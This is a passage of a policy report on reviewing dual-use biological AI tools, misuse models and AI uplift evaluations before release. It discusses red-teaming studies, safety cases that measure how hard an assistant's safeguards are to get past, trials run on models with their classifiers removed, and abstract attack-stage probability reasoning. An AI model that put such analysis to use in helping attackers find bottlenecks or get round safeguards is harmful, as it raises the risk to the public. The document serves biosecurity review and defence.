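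The best comparison for a model may be a tool that doesn't use AI. Anthony Gitter told the National Academies workshop that programs based on evolutionary conservation (the parts of a sequence that stay the same across related organisms) can perform about as well as AI models on certain tasks, such as predicting the traits of viruses. He also suggested using harmless tools as benchmarks for AI models.

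Comparing each model only with its latest rival can miss the cumulative effect of small improvements. If ten successive releases each cut the number of tests by a sixth, 60 tests become about 10, yet no single release looks important. Workshop participants worried that capabilities could gradually pass a dangerous level in this way without triggering any review. A committee can guard against this by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best public tool of three years earlier.

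### What a user would still need

A model that reduces the number of tests needed helps only people who can run tests. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) describes AI as speeding up a cycle in which engineers design something, build it, test it and learn from the result. A design model works mostly on a computer, so the user still has to build and test the design.

Lynda Stuart suggested considering what a design is supposed to do and how easily and accurately someone could make it in a laboratory. Altering and growing a virus takes far more skill and equipment than making a detergent enzyme, which many laboratories could do. Stuart also said that few people can now both generate a protein sequence and make the protein, although more computational groups are adding laboratories.

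Ease of use can matter more than accuracy. Suppose the public tool takes an expert a month to install, and the new model has the same hit rate but runs in a web browser. The table above would show no improvement, yet people who could not use the public tool would be able to use the new model. The reviewer should therefore compare what a particular kind of user can do with each tool, as well as the tools' best scores.

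AI agents, which can plan a task and operate other software, may reduce the need for computing skill. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, warns that connecting design tools to general-purpose AI could lower the barriers to misuse. Researchers have started to test the extent of this effect, including Lee, Worland and colleagues in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*. A reviewer who treats a tool as safer because it is hard to use should first try it with a current AI agent, and should expect the result to change over time.

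### Measuring benefit against the same baseline

A model's risk and benefit should be measured against the same baseline. Developers often compare the benefit with having no model at all, but play down the risk by pointing to existing tools. If a model saves an attacker 10 tests, it also saves a vaccine developer about 10 tests on the same task. A large improvement raises both the risk and the benefit, and the balance depends on who can use it. Vaccine developers already have laboratories, which most would-be attackers lack. That favours release, unless the model mainly helps with steps that only an attacker needs.

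For laboratory research, *A Simple Benefit Assessment Framework to Support Decisions on Human Pathogen Research* (2024) proposes assessing benefits alongside scientific merit and risk. It observes that people have defended the benefits of pathogen research most vigorously for the projects that others call dangerous. Reviewers therefore have good reason to ask for specifics, such as which vaccine group wants a model's predictions and what decision they would inform. The framework also treats benefits as smaller when a pathogen is unlikely to evolve naturally. Similarly, a model is less beneficial if it forecasts changes that only an engineer would make, because those forecasts mostly help with defence against engineered pathogens rather than preparation for changes that may soon occur naturally.

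### Weights, code, data and outputs

A trained model consists largely of its *weights*, the numbers set during training. A user who has the weights and working code can make as many predictions as they like, but one who has only the code must find data and pay for training. The data let other people build different and perhaps better models. Outputs, such as a ranked list of candidates, take the least skill to use, since the reader doesn't have to run anything. In the toxicity case, the outputs were the most sensitive part, because the company had used public data for its exercise.

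Participants at the National Academies workshop disagreed about which form of code is riskiest. Some thought public repositories spread dangerous work quickly because anyone can copy and modify the code. Others replied that much of this code is hard to run and that ready-to-run packages are more worrying. Each group has a different attacker in mind. A novice benefits most from software that runs at once, while an expert may prefer source code they can adapt. The reviewer should decide which kind of attacker the model would help more before recommending that the team withhold anything.

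Developers can also make a model's weights less dangerous by leaving data out of training, as EvolutionaryScale did with viral sequences for ESM3. The company left out some sequences from select agents and filtered out keywords related to pathogens. It internally evaluates how well a model analyzes sequences, predicts structure and fitness, and designs proteins in areas of concern. It also tests whether leaving out data reduces the risk.

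One ability that suffered was predicting viral fitness, roughly how well a virus functions and reproduces. This loss guards against misuse but also makes the model less useful to vaccine developers. Sofroniew called the decision to exclude the data cautious and said the company would keep considering whether to include such data in future models. Bloomfield and colleagues noted a similar trade-off in Evo 2. Excluding data offers only limited protection once a model's weights are public, because a capable user may be able to restore what the developers left out.

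Gitter's point about older tools also applies here. If a conservation-based program predicts the relevant viral traits equally well, leaving out viral data makes work harder for virologists but barely hinders an attacker. Developers should therefore compare a filtered model with public alternatives as well as with its unfiltered version. Excluding viral data is most useful when the unfiltered model would clearly outperform the available alternatives at a dangerous task and most of its legitimate users don't work on viruses.

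### What RAND's framework and index can add

Two schemes from RAND could make these judgements more consistent. *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper published on 2 September, recommends that federal agencies adopt an objective and transparent way to decide what counts as DGOF research. Its criteria come from the government's own definition, and RAND wants them to be precise enough for both human experts and AI systems to use in reviews. That precision would help because the policy doesn't put numbers on terms such as "non-trivial likelihood".

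A consistent definition would probably cover very few projects. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026) reports that Gene Godbold and colleagues, some of them at RAND, counted roughly 20,000 papers that mention "gain of function" in the title or abstract. Only 15 of them described experiments that met the federal criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research. With so few cases, even an AI reviewer with a 1 percent error rate would raise mostly false alarms, so a person would still have to check its work.

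The framework suits experiments better than models, because a committee applying criteria that require a biological agent will clear almost every purely computational project, even one whose outputs could be very useful to an attacker. The committee can still use those criteria to judge the experiment that a model's predictions would make possible.

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, designed their Global Risk Index for biological AI tools themselves. Zakaria describes how they defined categories, searched for tools, made a shortlist, surveyed the field, assessed individual tools and calculated a composite score. The eight categories are:

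- viral vector design;
- protein engineering;
- small biomolecule design;
- genetic modification and genome design;
- pathogen property prediction;
- immune system modelling and vaccine design;
- host–pathogen interaction prediction;
- experimental design, simulation and automation.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* selected 57 tools to represent the frontier from the 1,131 its search found. It scored each one on its *misuse-relevant capabilities* and its *maturity and availability*, which covers how developed the tool is and how easily people can get it. Based on the composite score, 13 tools were red (high concern), 15 were amber (to be assessed case by case), and the other 29 needed no immediate action.

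The red tools make up 23 percent of the shortlist and about 1 percent of everything the search found. Neither figure is a good estimate for biological AI in general, because the team chose the shortlisted tools for their advanced capabilities and did not fully assess most of the tools it found.

For a reviewer, the main limitation is that the two dimensions describe a tool by itself. A close copy of a red tool would presumably also be red, even if its release gave an attacker nothing new. The index is therefore better for finding tools that deserve attention than for deciding whether to release a new one. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index also doesn't publicly name the 57 tools. Withholding the names avoids advertising the most worrying tools, but it also prevents a university committee from looking up the nearest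 equivalent of the model it is reviewing.

An index can also go out of date quickly, and most of the shortlisted tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is therefore developing a continuously updated observatory, with summaries for the public and detailed assessments for trusted governments. It also plans a calculator that will estimate a model's risk from the characteristics and release plans that its developer enters. RAND says the result will not be a safety certificate, which is sensible because a developer who knows how the calculator works could choose answers that give a low score.

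### The verdict on Project A

A user of Project A's viral protein model could rank possible changes to the protein by predicted effect and look for improvements. A protein that works better in a laboratory test doesn't necessarily make a virus more dangerous, but it might, so the team can't rule out misuse. The team can check how accurate the model's predictions are without making anything, by training it on some of the published measurements and testing it on the rest.

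The comparison with public tools matters most. If scientists have already measured a change, their published result is a better guide than the model, so the model adds something only for changes that nobody has measured, including combinations of changes. The team should therefore withhold some measured combinations from training and check how often the model's top picks are improvements. It should then run the same test on two simple alternatives, a conservation-based program and a calculation that adds up the measured effects of the individual changes.

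If the model does only slightly better than these, as in the detergent example, the team should release the paper, the code and the weights. An attacker would gain little and would still need a laboratory that could alter and grow the virus. The benefit to vaccine developers would also be modest, but they could use the model immediately, and it would be more valuable if the virus is circulating and evolving. The team should leave out any ranked list of the best-scoring changes. People could regenerate the list from the weights, so leaving it out would hinder misuse only slightly, but it has almost no downside.

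If the model finds improvements several times as often as the alternatives, the team should keep the weights private until a virologist judges whether better function could lead to one of the seven outcomes. Leaving out the viral data would not help, because the model has no other training data. If the virologist thinks a dangerous outcome is plausible, the team can either provide managed access or not release the weights.

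The first result seems more likely for a model trained on public measurements of a single protein, so Project A should probably proceed to full release once the team has made the comparison. This conclusion would need review if the team added unpublished measurements of how well the protein escapes immunity, because the public could not look up the same information and the model would directly predict one of the listed outcomes.

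## How to assess a model of an attack or of AI-enabled misuse

To estimate how likely an attack is to succeed or how much harm it would do, a misuse model has to describe what the attacker must get right. Governments use such models to prioritise threats and find out which defences would help most. AI developers use them to interpret test results. If an AI system answers virology questions better than most virologists do, judging how dangerous it is also requires a model of how an attack proceeds and what the answers contribute to it.

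The best-documented dispute about publishing a misuse model took place in 2005 and had nothing to do with AI.

### The milk paper of 2005

Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford, and his graduate student Yifan Liu modelled what would happen if terrorists put a nerve toxin into the US milk supply. They estimated how many people would fall ill and how much earlier detection or different processing would reduce that number. The worst scenarios had hundreds of thousands of victims. Wein and Liu concluded that the government should stop relying on voluntary guidelines for the food industry.

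The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) accepted the paper and planned to publish it on 25 May, according to Check's *Bioterror paper gets online* (2005). The US health department objected. Stewart Simonson, its assistant secretary for public health emergency preparedness, called the paper a "road map for terrorists" in a letter quoted in Progressive Grocer's *Despite NAS Concerns, Nation's Got Safe Milk, Says Industry*. The department also said that it, not the academy, would have to deal with any dire consequences, according to HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism*.

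PNAS had already given the paper the special security review that many journals had promised in 2003 for dual-use work. It then held the paper back for four weeks and published it on 28 June "as originally accepted", in the words of the accompanying editorial, which McCook quotes in *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after all*. In that editorial, *Modeling attacks on the food supply* (2005), the academy's president, Bruce Alberts, argued that terrorists could already find anything useful in the article on the web, and that publishing analyses of terrorism can make a country safer. He said that warning the public and state governments would help federal officials get every dairy to adopt safer processing. He also suggested that the NSABB, then about to meet for the first time, use the paper as a case study.

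Simonson was right that the people who decide to publish seldom bear the consequences of a mistake. But his department was not neutral, because it includes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which issued the guidelines that Wein and Liu criticised. The objection also came very late. Wein had described the scenario in a *New York Times* essay in May, and he and Liu had briefed government and industry officials months before publication. The dispute then spread the story to more than 500 newspapers, by the dairy industry's count.

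### Was the milk model right?

The most damaging criticism of the paper came later and concerned its accuracy. Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association made it in the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006). He wrote that the FDA had raised the same scenario with the industry in 2002 and that dairies had been improving their security since then. He also thought the paper underestimated how well ordinary processing protects milk, though he acknowledged that Wein had relied on published experiments with other foods because the government's experiments with milk were not public. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Wein accepted that recent changes in processing might lower the casualty estimates.

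So secrecy helped make the model wrong and also prevented outsiders from checking the correction. A reviewer with access to the unpublished experiments could have improved the paper and made it less alarming.

Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist at the University of Maryland, disputed a different assumption in the same volume. The milk model assumes the attacker already has the toxin, and Leitenberg thought getting it was far harder than Wein supposed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and scientists, tried to get it and failed. Leitenberg counted only two deliberate contaminations of American food with a pathogen or toxin since 1945. An estimate of the harm from a successful attack does not measure how likely the attack is, and newspaper readers could easily miss the difference.

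Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, defended publication on other grounds. They argued that the health department's objection made sense only if officials knew the dairies had not fixed the weakness, in which case publicity could force the dairies to act. A company bears only part of the cost of an attack on its plant, so it tends to spend too little on prevention unless regulators or the public press it.

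That is a good argument, but it doesn't account for a partial fix. Alberts hoped for full compliance with the safer processing, which implies that some dairies had adopted it and others hadn't. Publication put pressure on those that hadn't, but it also made them more exposed until they did. Whether publishing was worthwhile depends on how fast those dairies could change, and neither side published an estimate of that.

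### EpiCast and other epidemic simulations

Most epidemic models would never cause a dispute like this, although their methods can be similar. EpiCast, developed at Los Alamos National Laboratory, is an *agent-based model*, which represents a population as many simulated people who follow rules about how they behave and interact. The course of the epidemic emerges from their contacts. Officials can use the model to compare how an epidemic develops with schools open and with schools closed.

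Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos used such models as her case study at the National Academies workshop in 2025. She suggested asking whether the research enables something harmful, whether someone without specialised knowledge could easily exploit or improve the model, and whether it could inform or inspire an attacker. The last test is too broad to separate risky models from others, since even a newspaper report of an outbreak could inspire someone. The second, ease of exploitation, is more useful, especially because most journals require authors to release their code. Del Valle also warned that risks can grow suddenly and out of proportion to the work that adds to them, so a reviewer should consider how a released model could be combined with other work.

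The question the team uses the simulation to answer also matters. Comparing vaccination plans for a circulating virus is ordinary public health work, but the same code could be used to search for the conditions under which every plan fails, which would produce something much closer to an attack plan. A health ministry might need that search as a stress test, so a reviewer shouldn't forbid it, but the results deserve a separate review even if the committee has already cleared the code.

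Participants in a breakout discussion at a National Academies workshop proposed watching for work that significantly alters the expected "return on investment" for doing harm. This criterion suits misuse models better than most other criteria do, because it applies even to work that contains no biology.

### How current models estimate AI-enabled misuse

Models of AI-enabled misuse mostly estimate how much an AI system changes an attacker's chances. The most detailed public examples concern cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models, each of which divides a different kind of attack into stages taken from a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. Each model estimates how AI affects the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm results.

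Experts provided the inputs by judging what an AI system's scores on two hacking benchmarks implied for each factor. The team also had language models play the part of experts. The team then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which many times over draws a value for each factor from the range the experts gave and calculates the result. This produces a spread of possible results instead of one number.

The spread in the experts' estimates shows how uncertain they are, but they could all be wrong in the same direction. The simulated experts are particularly weak evidence because they learned from much the same public writing. The link to benchmarks also stops working once AI systems get nearly every task right, because the score can no longer distinguish a capable system from a much more capable one.

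Other researchers ask people to estimate the final probability directly, without estimating each stage. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records on other questions. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. This estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and fell back to 0.4 percent if governments also required DNA suppliers to screen orders and developers safeguarded their models.

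Most of the experts expected AI to reach that score only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that a model available in April 2025 had already reached it. The experts were wrong about the part of the forecast that anyone could test soon, which is a reason to be careful with the rest.

The rest is very hard to test. If the true annual risk is 0.3 percent, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 0.997¹⁰, or about 97 percent. If the risk is 1.5 percent, the chance is still about 86 percent. A decade without an epidemic would only slightly favour the lower estimate, so forecasters in this field get almost no feedback. The fivefold increase is still useful as a summary of informed opinion, and governments have little better evidence to use.

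A third group of models appears in *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who hires testers to estimate how much effort it takes to get past an AI assistant's safeguards. The developer puts that estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how many would-be attackers the extra effort would discourage and how much risk remains.

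Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker succeeds 2 percent of the time alone and 4 percent of the time with the assistant. If safeguards deter three quarters of the attackers who would have used it, their average chance of success falls to 2.5 percent (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4). This result depends on how much the assistant helps and on whether testers are as persistent as real attackers. Controlled trials can measure only how much the assistant helps.

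### A three-stage example

An abstract three-stage attack shows why some parts of these models are more sensitive than others. The stages have success probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. As in Project B, these multiply, so the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.02. The table shows what happens if an attacker finds a way to make one stage certain to succeed.

| Change | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Whole attack |
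|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Stage 1 made certain | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Stage 2 made certain | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Stage 3 made certain | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |

Solving stage 2 multiplies the attacker's chances by 10, compared with 2 for stage 1 and 2.5 for stage 3. Making a stage certain multiplies the total probability by 1/p, where p is that stage's probability, so the hardest stage always offers the largest gain. An attacker with limited money should spend it there. That stage is also the most important barrier for a defender to preserve, and the one where an AI system should be most reluctant to help.

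The ranking is less useful to a defender who wants to add barriers. Halving the chance of success at any stage halves the total chance, from 0.02 to 0.01, so the defender should choose whichever stage is cheapest to make harder, which may not be stage 2. A list of bottlenecks therefore helps an attacker directly, but a defender also needs to know what each barrier would cost.

The example also shows how uncertain such estimates are. If each probability could be half or twice the stated figure, the total could be anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.16. Estimates of AI's relative effect are less sensitive to these errors. If the assistant doubles the probability at stage 2 and affects no other stage, it doubles the total, whatever the true figures for stages 1 and 3. A team should therefore trust its estimate of the factor by which AI changes the risk more than its estimate of the risk itself.

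Retries can change the result even more. Suppose an attacker can attempt stage 2 ten times, each attempt is independent, and nobody notices the failures. The chance of getting through at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, so stage 2 is no longer the bottleneck and the whole attack now succeeds 13 percent of the time. A reviewer should check whether the stage probabilities refer to one attempt or to a whole campaign, because confusing the two could lead a government to rely on a barrier that offers little protection.

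### Which parts need review

Reviewers can usually approve aggregate results because they give an attacker very little useful information. Countless sets of three probabilities multiply to 0.02, so nobody can work out the probability of each stage from that total. Similarly, a ratio such as "AI doubles the risk" doesn't show where AI helps.

Reviewers can usually approve the model's structure as well. It is no secret that an attacker has to plan, acquire, prepare and act, and Barrett and colleagues used a published catalogue. The exception is a structure that contains a route to harm nobody has described before, because the list of stages alone would disclose it.

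The stage probabilities need review because they show which stages are the main bottlenecks. The results of a *sensitivity analysis*, which shows how the total responds when one input changes, need review too. The table above is a simple example. If a team deletes the stage probabilities but publishes the last column, a reader can still recover them, for instance by dividing 0.02 by 0.20 to get 0.1. Teams may overlook this because publishing a sensitivity analysis is good modelling practice.

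Specific parameters about a real target or agent need the closest reading, and they are often easy to remove. In 2022, *The development and use of decision support framework for informing selection* modelled attacks with toxins to help set the amounts that regulations should permit. It called the contaminated food "Product X" because naming the food might have revealed a vulnerability. Readers could still follow the method and see that it assumed the worst case for the defender; a real attempt would probably cause fewer exposures.

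A total can become sensitive when a team calculates several of them. For example, separate risk figures for twenty foods rank them by their attractiveness as targets, which a single figure for the whole food supply does not do. Models built to set priorities produce such rankings by design, so their main result may need review even if the models have no stages.

### Do misuse models contain only public facts?

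Alberts's main argument, that terrorists could find everything important online, applies to most misuse models. Analysts who work from open literature and interviews seldom have secrets. A serious attacker may also learn little from a table of stages, because someone stuck on stage 2 already knows where the difficulty is. On this view, a committee that reviews misuse models is trying to protect information that is already public and that attackers don't need.

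If Wein and Liu had only repeated what everyone knew, though, their paper would have had no value to the dairies or the government. Shapiro and Siegel use the paper as an example of how analysts can use harmless public information to find previously unknown weaknesses. The judge in the *Progressive* case made a similar point about nuclear weapons. A reviewer should therefore assess the conclusion, which may be new even when the facts behind it are public.

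Some participants in the National Academies breakout groups noted that obscure information becomes riskier once AI systems can find and combine it. An attacker can then assemble the facts more easily without the paper, which weakens the case for withholding them. But AI search doesn't replace expert judgement about which stages are hardest, and a table based on interviews contains judgements that no search would have found. Such a table could save a lot of time for an attacker who hasn't started and is choosing between several routes.

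Most misuse models don't need the same review as design models, although both can help an attacker and neither can be recalled once released. Most misuse models don't generate new designs, and their sensitive content often fits in one table, which a team can separate from the rest. Reading that table takes far less work than testing a design model's predictions. The same review is reasonable for a misuse model that an outsider could load with details of a new target and run, such as a detailed simulation of a particular supply network.

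A misuse model can also stop being hazardous if the weakness it describes is fixed, whereas a design model stays capable for as long as someone keeps a copy. Shapiro and Siegel give the example of an earlier analysis, also by Wein, which used public data to find a weakness in US border checks and a remedy that works even if terrorists understand it. The government was adopting a version of that remedy. A reviewer should therefore ask who can fix the problem and whether they know about it. The team can privately tell a handful of AI developers or DNA suppliers, but if thousands of dairies have to act, publicity may be the only way to reach them all.

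Shapiro and Siegel's general rule is to share information when defenders can make better use of it than attackers can. They object that many discussions consider only how few steps a terrorist would need to exploit a finding, and ignore what defenders could do with it. Their rule is right for misuse models, but applying it requires an honest assessment of whether defenders will use the information. If no defender plans to use it, sharing it favors the attacker, even if the attacker gains little.

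Misuse models need a lighter review than design models. The review should concentrate on the table of stages and any ranking derived from it. One specialist in the field can usually complete it in a day or two. A full committee is worth convening if the specialist finds a new route to harm, details of a real target, or a model that others could easily run on their own targets.

### The verdict on Project B

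Project B should go ahead, and most of it can be public. The analysts' structure is ordinary, and readers can't tell from a ratio, such as the near-doubling in the earlier example, which stages the assistant makes easier.

The review should focus on the table of stages. Its most sensitive column compares each stage with and without AI, and an attacker could use that comparison to decide when to consult an assistant. The specialist should check the draft for sensitive details from the interviews, since experts often say more in conversation than they would publish, and should check both the table and the charts for results that reveal the stage probabilities. If the stages are as general as "acquire" and "prepare", and the probabilities are rough guesses, the table may reveal too little to justify withholding it.

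If the table identifies particular materials, suppliers or techniques, or if the experts agree closely on an unexpected bottleneck, the analysts should keep the table out of the public version. Readers then couldn't check the ratio themselves, but an outside expert who has seen the table could confirm the calculation. The milk case suggests choosing an expert with access to unpublished evidence, who may also find that one of the probabilities is wrong.

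The analysts should arrange this before the interviews begin, while they can still decide how specific the stages need to be. A model meant to estimate the overall effect of AI may never need the details that would make it dangerous.

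## How to review an uplift evaluation before it runs

An uplift evaluation tries to measure how much an AI system improves an attacker's chances, which a misuse model has to assume. Evaluators write questions about dangerous work, collect the system's best answers, or watch people learn laboratory skills. These activities can slightly increase the danger being measured, so someone should check beforehand that the measurement is worth the added risk.

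Two studies from February 2026 describe their precautions in enough detail to learn from. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports Active Site's laboratory trial, in which 153 people with little bench experience worked for eight weeks, about half of them with AI models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 57 novices worked on biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

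### What each kind of evaluation leaves behind

Question sets are the cheapest design. Experts write questions, such as why a laboratory procedure failed, and evaluators compare a model's answers with the experts' answers. The answer key can be more sensitive than the questions because it may record practical knowledge that textbooks leave out. Grading also adds to the hazard, because someone who can't tell good answers from bad has limited use for an unreliable model's ungraded answers but can use the grades to pick out the good ones.

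In expert probing, specialists question a model over many turns to try to draw out dangerous help, as the US nuclear agency's staff did with Claude. The transcript then contains the specialists' follow-up questions and corrections as well as the model's answers. An exercise can also leave behind attack plans. Chan and colleagues describe one in which RAND compared the viability of plans that people had drawn up with and without an AI model. RAND found no significant difference, but it still had to safeguard all the plans, including those made without AI.

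Agent tasks require an AI system to complete work on a computer using software tools. In a benchmark that Chan and colleagues review, agents designed DNA fragments, and one model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. Such tests leave behind working code and may also leave a *scaffold*, the software that lets a model plan, call tools and act on the results. A scaffold can make a system more capable than the model alone, and an evaluator can often reuse it with the next model, so a reviewer should treat it much like a design model.

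Controlled trials produce chat logs and search histories, and they also teach their participants, including the control group, which works without AI. This can happen even when a trial finds no uplift. In the Active Site trial, AI access made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks, but both groups practiced in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

Any of these designs can also involve a less restricted version of the model. In Hong and colleagues' study, participants used models without safety classifiers, the programs that block worrying requests. If a login to such a model or a copy of it remains after the study ends, that is also a by-product.

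Some by-products stay hazardous for much longer than others:

| By-product | Mostly comes from | When it stops helping an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answer keys | Question sets | When public models or textbooks give the same answers |
| Graded answers and transcripts | All designs | When a public model answers equally well, except for any expert corrections |
| Code and scaffolds | Agent tasks | When public tools do the same job |
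| Trained participants | Controlled trials | When their skills fade, since nobody can take the skills back |
| Less restricted models | Any design | When the developer ends access, unless someone has copied the model |

### Would the DURC criteria work?

One argument for holding evaluations to the same criteria as laboratory DURC is that research with similar risks should get similar review. On this view, evaluations pose similar risks because they produce knowledge that others could misuse, even if the evaluators' purpose is defensive.

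A good purpose makes evaluators less likely to misuse their results, but it doesn't protect a transcript on a badly secured server. Sean Ekins's team meant its list of toxic molecules as a warning, but the list would have been the same if the team had meant harm.

Evaluations also produce misusable knowledge, mostly in their by-products, though the result itself can be a mild hazard. Zhang and colleagues report that AI helped novices beat experts on some tests, and they acknowledge that this finding poses an *attention hazard*, meaning it could cause harm by drawing people's attention to a dangerous possibility. They published aggregate results without operational detail, and argued that concealing the findings would hold back the people who design safeguards. That seems right, especially as AI companies already publicise the same worry.

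Uplift evaluations carry risks similar to those of dual-use research of concern (DURC), but the US DURC criteria have to be rewritten before they can offer real protection. The criteria cover work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, and most evaluations don't change an agent at all. A committee that applied the criteria literally would therefore clear almost every evaluation, including one with no plan for handling its transcripts.

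Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, took the seven categories that the NSABB used for biology and found a counterpart for each in language models. For example, they compared changing an agent's host range to widening the range of people who can misuse a model, because models are getting cheaper to copy. They compared disrupting immunity to outpacing the tools that detect machine-written text, and making a population more susceptible to making society more dependent on AI. They concluded that research on language models and other generative AI can count as DURC, but they didn't want to prohibit it and thought self-regulation might be a suitable response.

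These counterparts fit almost any capable language model, so they can't help a committee separate a dangerous study from a harmless one. Grinbaum and Adomaitis see a related weakness in the biological framework, whose guidance asked scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible". They also recognise that DURC policy works mainly through public funding, which the big AI developers don't rely on. They see much of the label's value as political, because it would show that governments understand how strongly AI affects society.

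Grinbaum and Adomaitis's proposal covers AI research in general and treats evaluation as part of the remedy. They recommend standard benchmarks for intentional abuse and red-teaming by independent testers, with the results published alongside the model. But if research on language models is DURC, so are those tests, and someone would have to review them before anything is published. They don't discuss that case. Their idea of sharing responsibility along a chain of people and companies is more useful here. An evaluation has such a chain, from the expert who writes a question to the company that hosts the model, and a leak can happen anywhere along it.

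Evaluators also object to DURC review because they aim to produce a measurement. When virologists make a virus more transmissible, the result is the dangerous virus itself, whereas an evaluation's result is a score, and the team can keep that score while locking away or destroying almost everything else. This is a good reason to expect most evaluations to pass and to focus the review on how the team handles the by-products. It doesn't justify skipping the review, because a team that nobody has asked about its by-products may have no plan for them.

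Evaluators may also argue that a record of the model's answers adds almost nothing because the developer is going to release the model anyway, and millions of people will soon be able to ask it the same questions. This is true for a public model with its usual safeguards, but not if the evaluators used a less restricted version or if the transcripts contain an expert's corrections. The argument also fails if the developer hasn't decided whether to release the model, since the evaluation is supposed to inform that decision.

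The most practical objection is that review takes time. The federal body that reviews potential DGOF research has 90 days to make a recommendation. The Active Site trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and during it OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. If a 90-day review had started on the trial's opening day, both models would have been out for more than a month before the first volunteer started work. A new model also came out halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection, and only 11 percent of their participants used it.

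Review is only one cause of delay, though. Hong and colleagues' paper is dated 180 days after the last session, twice the length of a 90-day review. A 90-day wait for review matters most to a developer testing a finished model a few weeks before release, and least to a university that needs months to recruit volunteers. A reviewer can avoid much of that wait by approving a protocol instead of a particular model. Hong and colleagues' design suits this approach because it gave participants new models from three named developers as they came out. The approval would need a limit, such as sending any model that scores much higher on an agreed test back to the reviewer.

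### Three ways to organise the review

Under identical review, evaluations would go through the institution's committee and, where they met the criteria, the federal body. These committees have conflict-of-interest rules and must keep records. But they may have no members who understand AI, and their criteria would let almost every evaluation through, so identical review would take effort and catch very little.

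Another option is to leave the review to AI developers or to government institutes that test models. They have the expertise and can move quickly, and a government body can handle secrets, as the nuclear agency did for Anthropic. But a developer benefits from a test so easy that its results alarm no one, and from choosing which results outsiders see. A government institute has less to gain, but a small university team may be unable to get its attention. Separate reviewers could also apply different standards to the same hazard, and a team could then choose the most lenient reviewer.

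The third option is to keep one harm test for all research and use a faster procedure for evaluations. Reviewers would judge whether someone could directly use what the project produces to cause serious harm, and how much it would add to what they can already get. For an evaluation, they would apply that test to each by-product. A biosecurity specialist and someone who knows how AI evaluations work could read a protocol in perhaps two weeks, and either could refer it to a full committee. Two weeks is a guess, since no one has published figures on how long such reviews take.

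This option is the best of the three for most evaluations. It applies whether or not a project involves an agent, and it treats a transcript and a design model alike if they would help an attacker equally. Letting either reviewer refer a protocol produces nearly twice as many false alarms as with one reviewer, but each leads to a committee meeting instead of a 90-day wait. Government reviewers would still have to handle anything classified, and ordinary laboratory rules would still cover any evaluation that could make a real agent more dangerous.

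### Why a human-subjects committee can't fill the gap

Trials with people usually go to an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that protects research participants, and one approved Hong and colleagues' protocol. Because the IRB reads the plan before anyone enrols, it may seem sensible to have it consider the dual-use question too.

Under US rules, an IRB can count the new knowledge from an uplift trial as a benefit but can't count misuse of that knowledge as a risk. The Common Rule, the federal regulation on human research, is reproduced in HHS's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). It requires an IRB to weigh the risks to participants against the benefits, including the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. But the IRB should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it is responsible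 for. The rule's example is an effect on public policy, but an attacker's use of a published finding also fits the wording.

SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), advice from a committee that reports to the health secretary, treats this clause as a boundary. The committee wants IRBs to consider people outside a study, such as a relative who might catch an infection from a participant. It decides which harms count by *causal proximity*, meaning how directly a harm follows from the research. One of its examples is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of young offenders. The study could stigmatise these families directly, which an IRB should consider. It might also lead the authorities to put such families under surveillance, but the committee thinks that possibility is too speculative for an IRB to consider.

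By this standard, an IRB should consider a laboratory accident that could infect a volunteer's family. It would probably not consider harm from a volunteer who misuses a skill two years later, or from a stranger who learns from the paper that an AI model is worth consulting, because both depend on someone's later decision. An IRB could argue that teaching people dangerous skills endangers the public directly. SACHRP leaves some room for this, since it includes harms that come from a study's findings. But its examples of such harms are mainly stigma and loss of privacy, and it wants to limit how far IRBs extend their role.

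Many evaluations would never reach an IRB. If a team tests a model with written questions, there may be no human participants to protect. The Common Rule also mainly covers research that the federal government conducts or supports, so it may not apply to a company's private trial.

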